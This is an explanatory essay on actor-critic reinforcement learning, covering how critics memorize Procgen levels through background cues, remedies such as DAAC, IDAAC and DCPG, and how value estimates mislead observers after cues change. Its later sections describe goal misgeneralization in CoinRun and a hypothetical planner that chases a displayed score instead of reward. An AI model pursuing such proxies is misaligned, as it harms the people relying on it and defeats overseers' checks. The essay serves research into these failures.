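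If the agent is certain to finish in n steps, the value at the start is 10γ<sup>n</sup>. How much the two levels differ depends on the discount:

| Discount | Value, 24-step level | Value, 50-step level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.86 | 6.05 | 1.81 |
| 0.995 | 8.87 | 7.78 | 1.08 |
| 0.999 | 9.76 | 9.51 | 0.25 |

Raileanu and Fergus used a discount of 0.999. Whatever the discount, a critic can get both values right only if it distinguishes the levels, for example by associating a black background with a higher value than a blue one. The background pattern also changes slightly as the agent moves, so a critic that has memorized a level can estimate the agent's progress from it. The background is a spurious cue because repainting it would not change the return for the same actions.

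With a discount of 0.999, though, length is a small part of what the background can reveal. The PPO agents scored 7.3 on average in Ninja's training levels, so they reached the goal in about 73% of episodes. If an agent always finishes one level and finishes another half the time, the levels' values are about 10 and 5, a difference 20 times as large as the one due to length. Raileanu and Fergus describe the critic as memorizing the number of remaining steps, but it could also be memorizing how often the agent fails in each level.

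### Signs that the critic knew the levels

The PPO agent trained on 200 levels did give the black level a higher starting estimate than the blue one. Raileanu and Fergus also plotted its estimates over a run through a Ninja level. The correct value rises almost linearly because each step brings the reward closer, and the agent's estimate rose the same way. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. The plots for single levels of CoinRun, Climber and Jumper looked similar.

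A critic that has learned nothing specific to a level should change its estimate mainly when something informative, such as the goal, comes into view. A steady rise from the first step therefore suggests that the critic has learned to identify the level. But the plots show one level per game, and the rise could reflect either a count of the remaining steps or a falling risk of failure, since an agent further along has fewer bombs ahead of it.

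In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, Raileanu and Fergus measured how much the value estimate for the first observation varied across 200 levels. The variation generally shrank as the number of training levels grew. Every agent had trained on these 200 levels, so the agents with more training levels distinguished less between levels they had already seen.

### Higher value loss, better test scores

For each game, Raileanu and Fergus trained six PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most games, the agents whose critics made larger prediction errors (a higher value loss) scored better on new levels. This is surprising because a more accurate critic usually goes with better performance in a single environment.

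Memorization can explain why a critic's loss rises with the number of training levels. Suppose an agent always finishes one level and finishes another half the time, each finish earns a reward of 10, and there is no discounting. A critic that recognizes the levels predicts 10 and 5, and its average squared error is 12.5, all from the second level, whose outcome is unpredictable. A critic that can't tell them apart predicts 7.5 for both, and its error is 18.75. With thousands of levels, the critic can't memorize each one, so its loss rises.

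But the number of training levels also affects the policy directly, because more levels give it more varied practice. Both the value loss and the test score would rise with the number of levels even if the critic's memory did not harm the policy, so the correlation is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. A better test keeps the number of levels fixed and changes what the policy network learns from.

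### How the background reaches the policy

PPO agents that learn from images usually share one network between the policy and the critic. If encoding the background reduces the value loss, the shared features come to describe it, and the policy's output layer can then use it. For example, the policy might learn to jump at a particular patch of scenery in the blue level, but the same patch could be above a bomb in a new level.

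The policy's output layer could also learn to ignore these features, so experiments have to check whether they cause harm. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how they could. An agent that inspects parts on an assembly line might learn that three parts on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. This rule works on the training levels but fails on others.

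### Separating the policy from the critic

Raileanu and Fergus propose two algorithms. Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC) separates the policy and value networks and trains the policy network on advantages. Invariant DAAC (IDAAC) adds a penalty on features that reveal the order of events.

The simplest remedy would be to give the critic its own network and change nothing else. According to Raileanu and Fergus, earlier experiments with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) showed that this made training drastically worse, with no progress in many games. They attribute this to the policy's sparse, noisy training signal; the value loss gives the network a steadier signal for learning useful features. As *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) explains, PPG periodically distils the value function into the policy network, training it to predict values too. This restores the steady signal, but it also rewards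 the policy network for using the background again.

DAAC gives the policy network advantages to predict instead. The policy network maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a L_A, \qquad L_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(A_\theta(s_t, a_t) - \hat{A}_t\right)^2\right]$$

Here J<sub>π</sub> is the usual PPO objective, S<sub>π</sub> rewards varied actions, and L<sub>A</sub> is the error in the predicted advantages. The targets Â<sub>t</sub> come from the separate critic through generalized advantage estimation. The critic trains on complete discounted returns, with nine passes over each batch of data compared with one for the policy.

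Advantages depend less on the level than values do. Suppose an agent that normally runs straight to the goal stands still for one step. The reward arrives one step later, so the advantage of standing still is −(1 − γ)V, or −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. Jumping into a bomb that ends the episode has an advantage of −9.76 in the black level and −9.51 in the blue one. The bomb's advantage differs by 0.25 between the levels, but almost all the variation in the advantages comes from the action, so a network learning them gains little by recognizing the level. The values in this example vary only with the level and the agent's position in it.

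IDAAC adds a third network, the discriminator. During training:

1. The algorithm picks two observations from the same episode and runs both through the policy network's feature layers.
2. The discriminator receives the two lists of features and estimates the probability D that the first observation came earlier. It trains to get this right.
3. The feature layers train to make the discriminator unsure, by minimizing

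$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - D)$$

This loss is smallest at D = ½, where it is 0.69. If the discriminator is 90% confident, the loss is 1.20, whether or not it is right. Features that reveal the number of remaining steps would let the discriminator tell which of the two observations came first, so training discourages such features. The penalty has a weight of 0.001 and applies only to the policy network.

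Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that making features independent of the remaining steps won't help in every problem. They expect the largest gains in tasks where episodes vary in length and the agent sees only part of the environment and must reach a goal. In a task with a real deadline, such as the Queue of Cars, the penalty would hurt the policy, because the best action depends on the time left.

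### Changing only the background

Raileanu and Fergus tested the features directly in Ninja, Jumper and Climber. They collected 1,000 observations from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each observation with different backgrounds, and measured how much each network's outputs changed. This test changes a single cue, as does the first half of the paired-state test.

The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG trained on the same 200 levels. Their predicted advantages also changed less overall than the predicted values of PPO and PPG, but this comparison is hard to interpret because advantages are usually much smaller than values and would probably change less anyway. The comparison also leaves out DAAC's own critic, so it doesn't measure how strongly the separate value estimate depends on the background.

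The action probabilities changed by about the same amount for all the methods. Raileanu and Fergus call this result inconclusive, because some Procgen actions have the same effect. In Ninja, for example, two different actions move the agent to the right, so a policy that switches between them has different action probabilities but plays the same. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that between 32% and 66% of the randomness in PPO policies in eight Procgen games was between actions with identical effects. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before comparing policies would remove the ambiguity, but nobody appears to have repeated the background test this way.

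### Scores on Procgen

The table gives average scores over the 16 games after 25 million training steps, as a percentage of PPO's score. PLR chooses training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them, and UCB-DrAC trains on altered copies of the images.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PLR | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
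| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better than DAAC on the training levels but worse on new ones, as one would expect if training the policy network on values encouraged memorization. The discriminator penalty added only 1.4 points on new levels. With ten runs per method and a standard deviation of about 6, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8, so the penalty may not have helped.

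DAAC's gains over PPO are largest in games where the Ninja example applies least. On new levels, DAAC scored 4.8 times as much as PPO in BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish, and 4.0 times as much in Plunder, where the player fires at ships. In Ninja, DAAC scored 6.8, 15% more than PPO's 5.9, while PLR scored 7.2. DAAC's median improvement over PPO across games was 31%. Neither BigFish nor Plunder involves finding a way to a distant goal, so much of the average gain probably comes from some other benefit of separate networks.

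Reporting scores as percentages of PPO's can also hide how weak an agent is. In Heist, DAAC scored 3.3 on new levels, 32% more than PPO's 2.5. But Keshari measured an average of 3.15 in Heist for an agent that acts at random. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test levels, but DAAC's gain may only have brought it up to chance.

### What the ablations isolate

Raileanu and Fergus also tested two altered versions of DAAC with five runs each. One has separate networks, but its policy network predicts values instead of advantages. The other is a single shared network, as in PPO, with an added output for advantages. DAAC beat both versions in most games, on training levels and on new ones, and all three were about equal in CaveFlyer and Maze.

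The version with separate networks is more informative because it had the same kind of critic as DAAC. An accurate critic alone therefore doesn't explain DAAC's better performance, and what the policy network learned to predict also mattered. The shared version shows that predicting advantages doesn't fix the problem while the value loss still shapes the features. It also couldn't train the critic for nine passes and the policy for one, so comparing it with DAAC changes two things at once.

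Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps. They also report that the value estimate from DAAC's separate critic still rises linearly with the episode step. They consider this harmless because the policy has its own network, but the estimate still depends on the scenery, which matters to anyone who uses it as a forecast.

### Delayed critics in a shared network

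Later researchers agree that critics memorize levels but disagree about what to do about it. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, restrained the critic instead of isolating it. They first measured the critic's stiffness by comparing the directions of the weight changes that would reduce its error on two different states. When stiffness is high, learning about one state also improves the estimate for the other. In PPG agents, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200, which suggests that the critic was storing states separately.

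Two restraints on the critic, a penalty on large value estimates and a lower discount of 0.995, improved average scores on both training and new levels. Level length doesn't easily explain the benefit of the lower discount. As the first table shows, the lower discount increases the difference between the two Ninja levels from 0.25 to 1.08, so recognizing them would help a critic more. Ninja may not be typical, but the average improvement must have come from something other than hiding the length of the level.

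The restraints also stopped the critic from reaching accurate estimates later in training. Moon and colleagues therefore developed Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), which uses one shared network but trains its value output less often and on much more data at a time. Between these updates, a penalty keeps the value estimates close to their previous values. DCPG's estimates were too low early in training but later caught up with the true values.

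On new levels, DCPG scored 184.5% of PPO's average, PPG 160.3% and DAAC 136.7%. So a shared network can generalize better than separate ones, and PPG beat DAAC, reversing their order in the original DAAC study. More than half of DAAC's drop comes from Plunder, where it scored 5.6 instead of 20.7. Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game and state that the original DAAC results used different settings for each. However, the original paper reports using the single set of values it describes as best overall. The instructions for Raileanu and Fergus's code offer both a common default and a switch for the best settings per game. It is unclear from these documents which was used for the published scores, but DAAC's lead over PPG in the original study is not a reliable result.

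Robotics offers weaker evidence of problems with critics. *WCM* (2026) trained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Setting the value estimate to 0 for every observation gave better results in unfamiliar conditions than using a trained critic, and similar results in familiar ones. This is a single comparison, and it doesn't show what the critic had overfitted to.

### Measuring what each network knows about the level

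Garcin and colleagues estimated how much information about the training level a network's features keep in all 16 Procgen games. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The shared features of PPO kept 65.2% of the information about the level available in the images. With separate networks, the policy's features kept 52.3% and the critic's 88.4%. This is the strongest evidence that estimating values takes more level-specific information than choosing actions.

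They also proved that the expected drop in return from training levels to new ones is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A; L)}$$

where |L| is the number of training levels, D is twice the largest possible size of a value, and I(Z<sub>A</sub>; L) is the information about the level in the policy's features. Reducing this information by 20%, as separation did, lowers the limit by about 11%. The formula only gives an upper limit, and the actual drop can be much smaller.

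Their other results fit the original account less well. Using separate networks was enough to improve PPO's scores on both training and new levels, and separate PPO beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. This contradicts the claim that simple separation ruins training. The difference may arise because their version used one pass for the policy and nine for the critic, as DAAC does. Adding advantage prediction had no noticeable effect on scores and left the level information in PPO's policy features almost unchanged, at 53.2%. DAAC's benefit may therefore come mainly from removing the value loss from the policy network.

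PPG is harder to explain because its policy features kept 75.5% of the level information, more than those of shared PPO, yet it generalizes better. Garcin and colleagues found that training the policy network on values helps when each batch is large and varied, presumably because the network then learns what values have in common across levels. So features that identify the level don't always hurt generalization, and a policy network can benefit from training on values without overfitting to them. The study doesn't test the scenery clock directly, because it measured whether features identify the level, not whether they reveal the remaining steps.

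A separate critic still influences the policy through the advantages, and so affects which data the agent collects. The policy features of separate PPO were not trained on the value loss, yet they contained 37% more information about values than those of shared PPO. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the agent visiting situations that reveal more about their value. They found that this influence on data collection generally worsened performance. The critic's dependence on scenery may therefore harm the policy more than the original study assumed.

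### Telling the critic which level it is in

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, give the level number to the critic but not to the policy, which is the opposite approach to delayed critics. They argue that a critic that can't distinguish levels distorts the advantages. For example, suppose an agent chooses between three actions in an easy or a hard environment. The rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the easy one and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first action is always best. If the agent picks each action equally often, the average reward is 0.9 in the easy environment, 0.2 in the hard one and 0.55 overall.

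A critic that predicts 0.55 everywhere gives the worst action in the easy environment an advantage of 0.25 and the best action in the hard environment an advantage of −0.15, so training reinforces the first and discourages the second. These errors cancel on average, and Liu and colleagues prove that the agent still learns to choose the best action in this simple setting. But learning is less steady. With the correct values, 0.9 for the easy environment and 0.2 for the hard one, the best action has a positive advantage in both.

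Across the 16 Procgen games, two versions of this critic raised the average score on 600 new levels per game by 21.2% and 40.8% over a critic that didn't receive the number. This supports the claim that accurate values require information about the particular level, and shows that such accuracy can help the policy generalize. The number also gives the critic a way to recognize the level without the background, although it's impossible to tell from scores alone whether the critic stopped using the background.

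*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopted DAAC because of the original argument about values and actions, so the idea is still in use. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the plots of value against episode step, or changed the background and recorded a separate critic's estimate. If a critic is given the level number, the number of a new level has no learned meaning, so the critic must rely on the image alone.

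## What a value estimate tells an observer after the cue changes

An observer can read a critic's value estimate at any moment, but nobody knows the return until the episode ends. If somebody has hidden the score or lengthened the game, the estimate may be wrong, and the observer may not be able to tell from the number alone.

### Four changes to the same critic

Take the level with 100 coins again, where a counter shows how many the agent has collected. The agent ignores the counter and collects one coin per step until none are left. After x coins, the undiscounted return is 100 − x. The critic relies equally on the coins it can see and on the counter, as the critic with two matching inputs did:

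$$\hat{V} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}x - \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

Here c is the number on the counter. In training, c always equals x and the estimate is exact. When they differ, the error is ½(x − c).

Removing the counter leaves an unfamiliar blank patch in the network's input. If the network treats the patch as a zero, its estimate after 80 coins is 60, although only 20 coins remain. If the counter freezes at 40, from then on the estimate falls half as fast as it should, and the critic still predicts 30 more coins when the level is empty.

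Rescaling the counter can cause errors that are obvious or hard to notice. If the counter shows ten points per coin, the estimate is already −10 after 20 coins, and an observer would know at once that something is wrong because the game has no negative rewards. If it shows half a point per coin, the estimate after 80 coins is 40, which looks plausible but is twice the correct value.

Changing the time limit leaves the cue intact. Suppose the coins never run out, every episode ends after 100 steps, and the critic's input includes a clock that counts the steps t, so its estimate is 100 − t. If the designers extend the limit to 150 steps, the estimate is 50 too low at every step up to the old limit, and if they shorten it to 90, the estimate is 10 too high.

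The table also shows the TD error, which an observer can calculate from the rewards and two successive estimates. The error would be 0 throughout if the estimates were correct.

| Change | Estimate after 80 steps | Correct return | TD error per step before the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter removed, read as 0 | 60 | 20 | +0.5 |
| Counter frozen at 40 | 40 | 20 | +0.5 after the freeze |
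| Ten points per coin | −340 | 20 | −4.5 |
| Half a point per coin | 40 | 20 | +0.25 |
| Limit extended from 100 to 150 | 20 | 70 | 0 up to step 100 |
| Limit shortened from 100 to 90 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

TD errors with the same sign at every step reveal every change to the counter, though perhaps slowly. In a game with random events, the TD errors might have a standard deviation of 2. An offset of 0.25 would then equal two standard errors only after about 256 steps, which is more than two levels.

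An observer can't detect a changed time limit from the TD errors until an episode reaches the old limit or stops short of it, as with the robot whose limit was lifted. The observer can instead compare the first estimate of an episode with the total reward at the end. For the extended limit, these would be 100 and 150. But this comparison would miss the removed counter, where the first estimate is 100 and the agent collects 100 coins, because the estimate's error is 0 at the start and only builds up later. An observer therefore needs both checks, and must be able to see the rewards to use either.

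### How the error affects advantages

Any estimate can be written as the true value plus an error that depends on the cue:

$$\hat{V}(s, c) = v_\pi(s) + e(s, c)$$

The one-step estimate of an action's advantage is then

$$\delta = \left[R + \gamma v_\pi(s') - v_\pi(s)\right] + \gamma\, e(s', c') - e(s, c)$$

The part in brackets is what a perfect critic would give. The rest comes from the error.

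If a value estimate is too high by 50 in every state and γ is 0.99, the error adds 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5 to the one-step advantage estimate of every action. A value estimate can therefore be badly wrong without changing how the actions rank.

Actions that end the episode are an exception. Their target contains no estimate for a next state, so the false part is −50 instead of −0.5. A critic that is 50 too high makes ending the episode look 49.5 worse than it is, relative to continuing. A critic that is 50 too low makes it look 49.5 better, so training would discourage a fatal mistake less than it should.

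If the cue jumps, the error can change within a single step. Suppose an action adds points to the display without earning any reward, and this raises the error from 0 to 50. The action then receives a false advantage of 49.5. With generalized advantage estimation and λ = 0.95, earlier actions also receive part of the false advantage. If the error stays at 50, the false advantage is about 42 for the action itself and 22 for the action ten steps before. A jump unrelated to the agent's action, such as a random display fault, gives a false advantage to whatever the agent happened to be doing. Over many visits, these false advantages cancel out and only add noise.

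Errors that change gradually can also favour one action. In the coin level, standing still has a TD error of 0 whatever the counter does. With ten points per coin, collecting a coin has a TD error of −4.5, so further training would at first discourage collecting coins. With a frozen counter, the TD error is +0.5, so training would encourage collecting them.

The formula also explains why a changed time limit is so hard to notice. The false part is 0 whenever e(s, c) = γ e(s′, c′), that is, when the error grows by about 1% per step at a discount of 0.99. If a critic has a clock, its error grows at exactly this rate after the time limit changes.

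### Systems that use the estimate in different ways

A trained PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so changing a cue that affects only the critic makes the value estimate wrong without changing how the agent plays. The policy can also fail on an altered screen while the critic's estimate stays high. In both cases, an observer can't judge from the agent's play whether to trust the estimate.

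A Q-learning agent does act on its estimates, but only their order affects its choice. Suppose the two best actions have values of 10 and 9.8. Errors of 50 and 50.3 turn these into estimates of 60 and 60.1, so the agent picks the worse action. Action values in the same state are often this close. In the Ninja example, standing still for a step lowered a value of nearly 10 by only about 0.01. A small error can therefore change the agent's behaviour, and a huge one may have no effect on it.

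If the agent is still training, the critic's errors can mislead the policy, but further training can also correct them. The speed of correction depends on the targets. Complete returns contain no estimates, so training on them moves the critic directly towards the right value. One-step targets include the critic's own error. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant error of 50 adds 49.5 to the target. Even if each round of training moved every estimate all the way to its target, the error would shrink by only 1% per round and take 69 rounds to halve.

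Language-model training offers some evidence that critics get worse as their inputs become less familiar. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a standard critic with a generative one, both trained on a set of mathematics problems. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower than the standard critic's on that set, and less than half as large on harder competition problems. The paper suggests that the standard critic's feedback deteriorates as the policy moves away from its starting point, which would explain why the gap in the policies' performance kept growing. The experiment didn't alter any cues, so it shows that unfamiliar inputs increase the error but not which feature is responsible.

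A system that searches uses the estimate more directly. It simulates several plans, uses the estimate to score the situation at the end of each, and picks the best plan. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of 50 adds 47.5 to a five-step plan and 45.2 to a ten-step plan, so it slightly favours short plans. It adds nothing to a plan that ends the episode. Errors that differ between plans do more harm, because the search favours plans whose values are overestimated. If 100 plans are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the chosen plan's estimate is on average about 25 too high.

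The same concern applies to planners that propose a target situation and then try to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a learned estimator can protect such a planner by rejecting bad targets, and that the planner is less likely to favour a bad target when the estimator makes fewer errors about which targets the agent can reach. An estimator that relied on a displayed number would protect the planner only while that number was right.

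An operator might also use the estimate to raise an alarm, for example when it drops below 20. If the estimate is always 50 too high, the alarm won't go off until the true value is below −30. An alarm that responds to sudden drops avoids this problem, but a display fault can set it off. It also misses a shortened time limit, because the clock-based estimate keeps falling by 1 per step.

### Easier games, lower scores

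Most evidence of what happens after a change consists of game scores. In the broadest test, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 17 Atari games and tested them on about 30 altered versions without further training. Most alterations made the game easier or left its difficulty unchanged. The researchers made the changes by writing to the game's memory, so they affected the game as well as the picture.

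The comparison also included people, who were recruited without regard to gaming skill. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The table shows six of the 15 games in this comparison. IMPALA is an actor-critic training method, used here with a deeper network than PPO's.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered | People, original | People, altered |
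|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 7.6 | 33 | 35 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 951 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 | 997 | 674 |

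People scored higher on 13 of the 15 altered games. Even IMPALA, which handled the changes best among the agents that learned from the full screen, lost more than half its score on 10 of the games. People may have improved partly through practice, because they all played the original first. Practice seems unlikely to explain gains as large as those in Frostbite, and it doesn't explain the agents' losses.

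An agent's score can fall even when it reads the screen correctly. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching enemies and by reaching a young kangaroo at the top of the level. Delfosse and colleagues note that agents favour fighting over the rescue. Without enemies, such an agent scores 0 because its habit no longer earns points. In the altered Pong, where agents also failed in the object-masking study, the cause is closer to a misleading cue. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball's height, and agents use its position to judge where the ball is. When the paddle stood still, PPO's result fell from 18 points ahead to 15 behind.

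The published results include game scores but no value estimates, and none of the alterations targets a displayed score or timer. The results show that policies often depend on correlations that hold only in the original game. They don't show whether a critic in the enemy-free Kangaroo would have predicted a return near 0 or kept predicting its usual return while the agent earned nothing.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) makes that measurement easier by reimplementing more than 45 Atari games so that a researcher can edit the rules, images or stored state after any step. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games scored lower under most of the alterations, again including simplifications. The main results are returns, as before. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some alterations change which strategy is best, so researchers should report simplifications, visual changes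 and reward changes separately.

### A policy and a critic with different proxies

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents avoided obstacles as well as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

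The researchers then looked at the critic, which shared most of its network with the policy. They recorded its output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level, which no longer predicted reward once the coin had moved. Because the training setup rescaled the rewards, the critic's output isn't in units of the coin's reward of 10, so the test shows what the estimate depends on but not how large the error is in points.

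Finally, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. They conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. They add that such a mismatch between policy and critic could send an agent to the wrong place even if its critic had learned the true values.

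The mismatch is less strange if we read the estimate as a forecast of reward. In training, the wall came into view just before the reward arrived, and the episode ended there, so a high estimate at the wall predicts that reward is near. No training level contained anything beyond the wall, so the estimates there were extrapolations. A planner that chose its moves by the critic's estimates would probably have stayed near the wall. The trained policy doesn't use those estimates to choose its moves, so they didn't keep it there.

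Behaviour can also be ambiguous, because an agent may reach a goal it isn't pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end still picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* attributes the small difference to better avoidance of monsters and lava, and concludes that the agent was heading for the end and met the coin in passing.

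More varied training levels reduce the problem for policies. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Neither result shows whether the critic's estimates improved too.

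### From an estimate to a goal

It is tempting to read an agent's aims from its value estimates. For a displayed score, the argument would run as follows:

1. The agent's value estimate rises with the displayed score.
2. Value estimates show what an agent pursues.
3. So the agent pursues the displayed score.

Showing that a value estimate depends on the displayed score requires an experiment such as the paired-state test, because the score and the agent's progress rise together in ordinary play. Even a proven dependence can have either sign. In the coin level, the estimate falls as the counter rises, yet the agent collects every coin, so the sign doesn't show whether an agent seeks or avoids points.

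The link between estimates and aims is the weaker premise. A value estimate is a forecast of reward, and a forecast can use evidence that the forecaster doesn't care about. A cook who checks the kitchen timer expects the egg to be ready soon but doesn't care about the timer itself. Likewise, a critic that raises its estimate when the score goes up may be using the score only as a sign that the agent is in an easy level. In CoinRun, inferring the policy's goal from the value estimate would have led to the wrong prediction that the agent stays at the wall.

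Some agents act on their value estimates. A planner that picks whichever situation has the highest estimate will seek out anything that raises the estimate, whether or not it brings reward. If a switch in the level added 20 points to the display and raised the estimate, the planner would make a detour to press it, and an observer could fairly describe it as chasing the display. A Q-learning agent would do the same if its estimate for pressing the switch were high enough, but this is less certain because it learns a value for each action without working out how the action would change the display. A PPO agent could learn to press the switch during further training, because a jump in the estimate creates a false advantage.

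A planner that chases the display may want reward and wrongly predict that a higher display brings it, or its goal may be the display itself. Both lead to the same behaviour in training, where the display and the reward rise together. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It adds that knowing an agent's model of the world helps to predict what it will do in new situations, but only for a given goal.

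An experimenter could separate the two meanings with a planner that has an accurate model of the game and uses the critic only to score the situations at the end of its plans. A test level offers two switches:

- The left switch adds 20 points to the display and gives no reward.
- The right switch gives a reward of 5 and leaves the display alone.

Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 0.5 for each displayed point. Without discounting, the planner values the left switch at 10 and the right one at 5, so it goes left. The experimenter then trains the critic on complete returns from levels with a left switch until a higher display no longer raises the estimate, and offers the choice again. A planner that used the display as evidence of reward now goes right. If a planner still goes left, giving up a reward of 5, something other than its reward forecast is affecting its choice, such as a term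 in its planning objective that counts displayed points.

For a PPO agent, the test would have to include further training of the policy with the corrected critic, because retraining the critic alone can't affect a fixed policy. If the agent then stops pressing the left switch, it is hard to say whether training removed a goal or corrected a habit.

There is some evidence that an agent pursues what its network responds to. Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that earned no reward. Agents trained on this game kept some saliency on the unrewarded ball and still played it in a separate test where they could reach only one ball at a time. They preferred the rewarded ball, which also had more saliency. But the saliency maps, like those for their other games, don't isolate the critic, so they don't show that a high value estimate would have predicted the choice.

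The closest example of an agent pursuing a display comes from another task, in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let agents open more chests. In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collected keys appeared as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, with a chest still unopened. The network probably didn't distinguish the icons from keys in the maze. The evidence is only behavioural because the researchers didn't report the critic's estimates for this task, so it is unknown whether they rose as the agent approached the icons.
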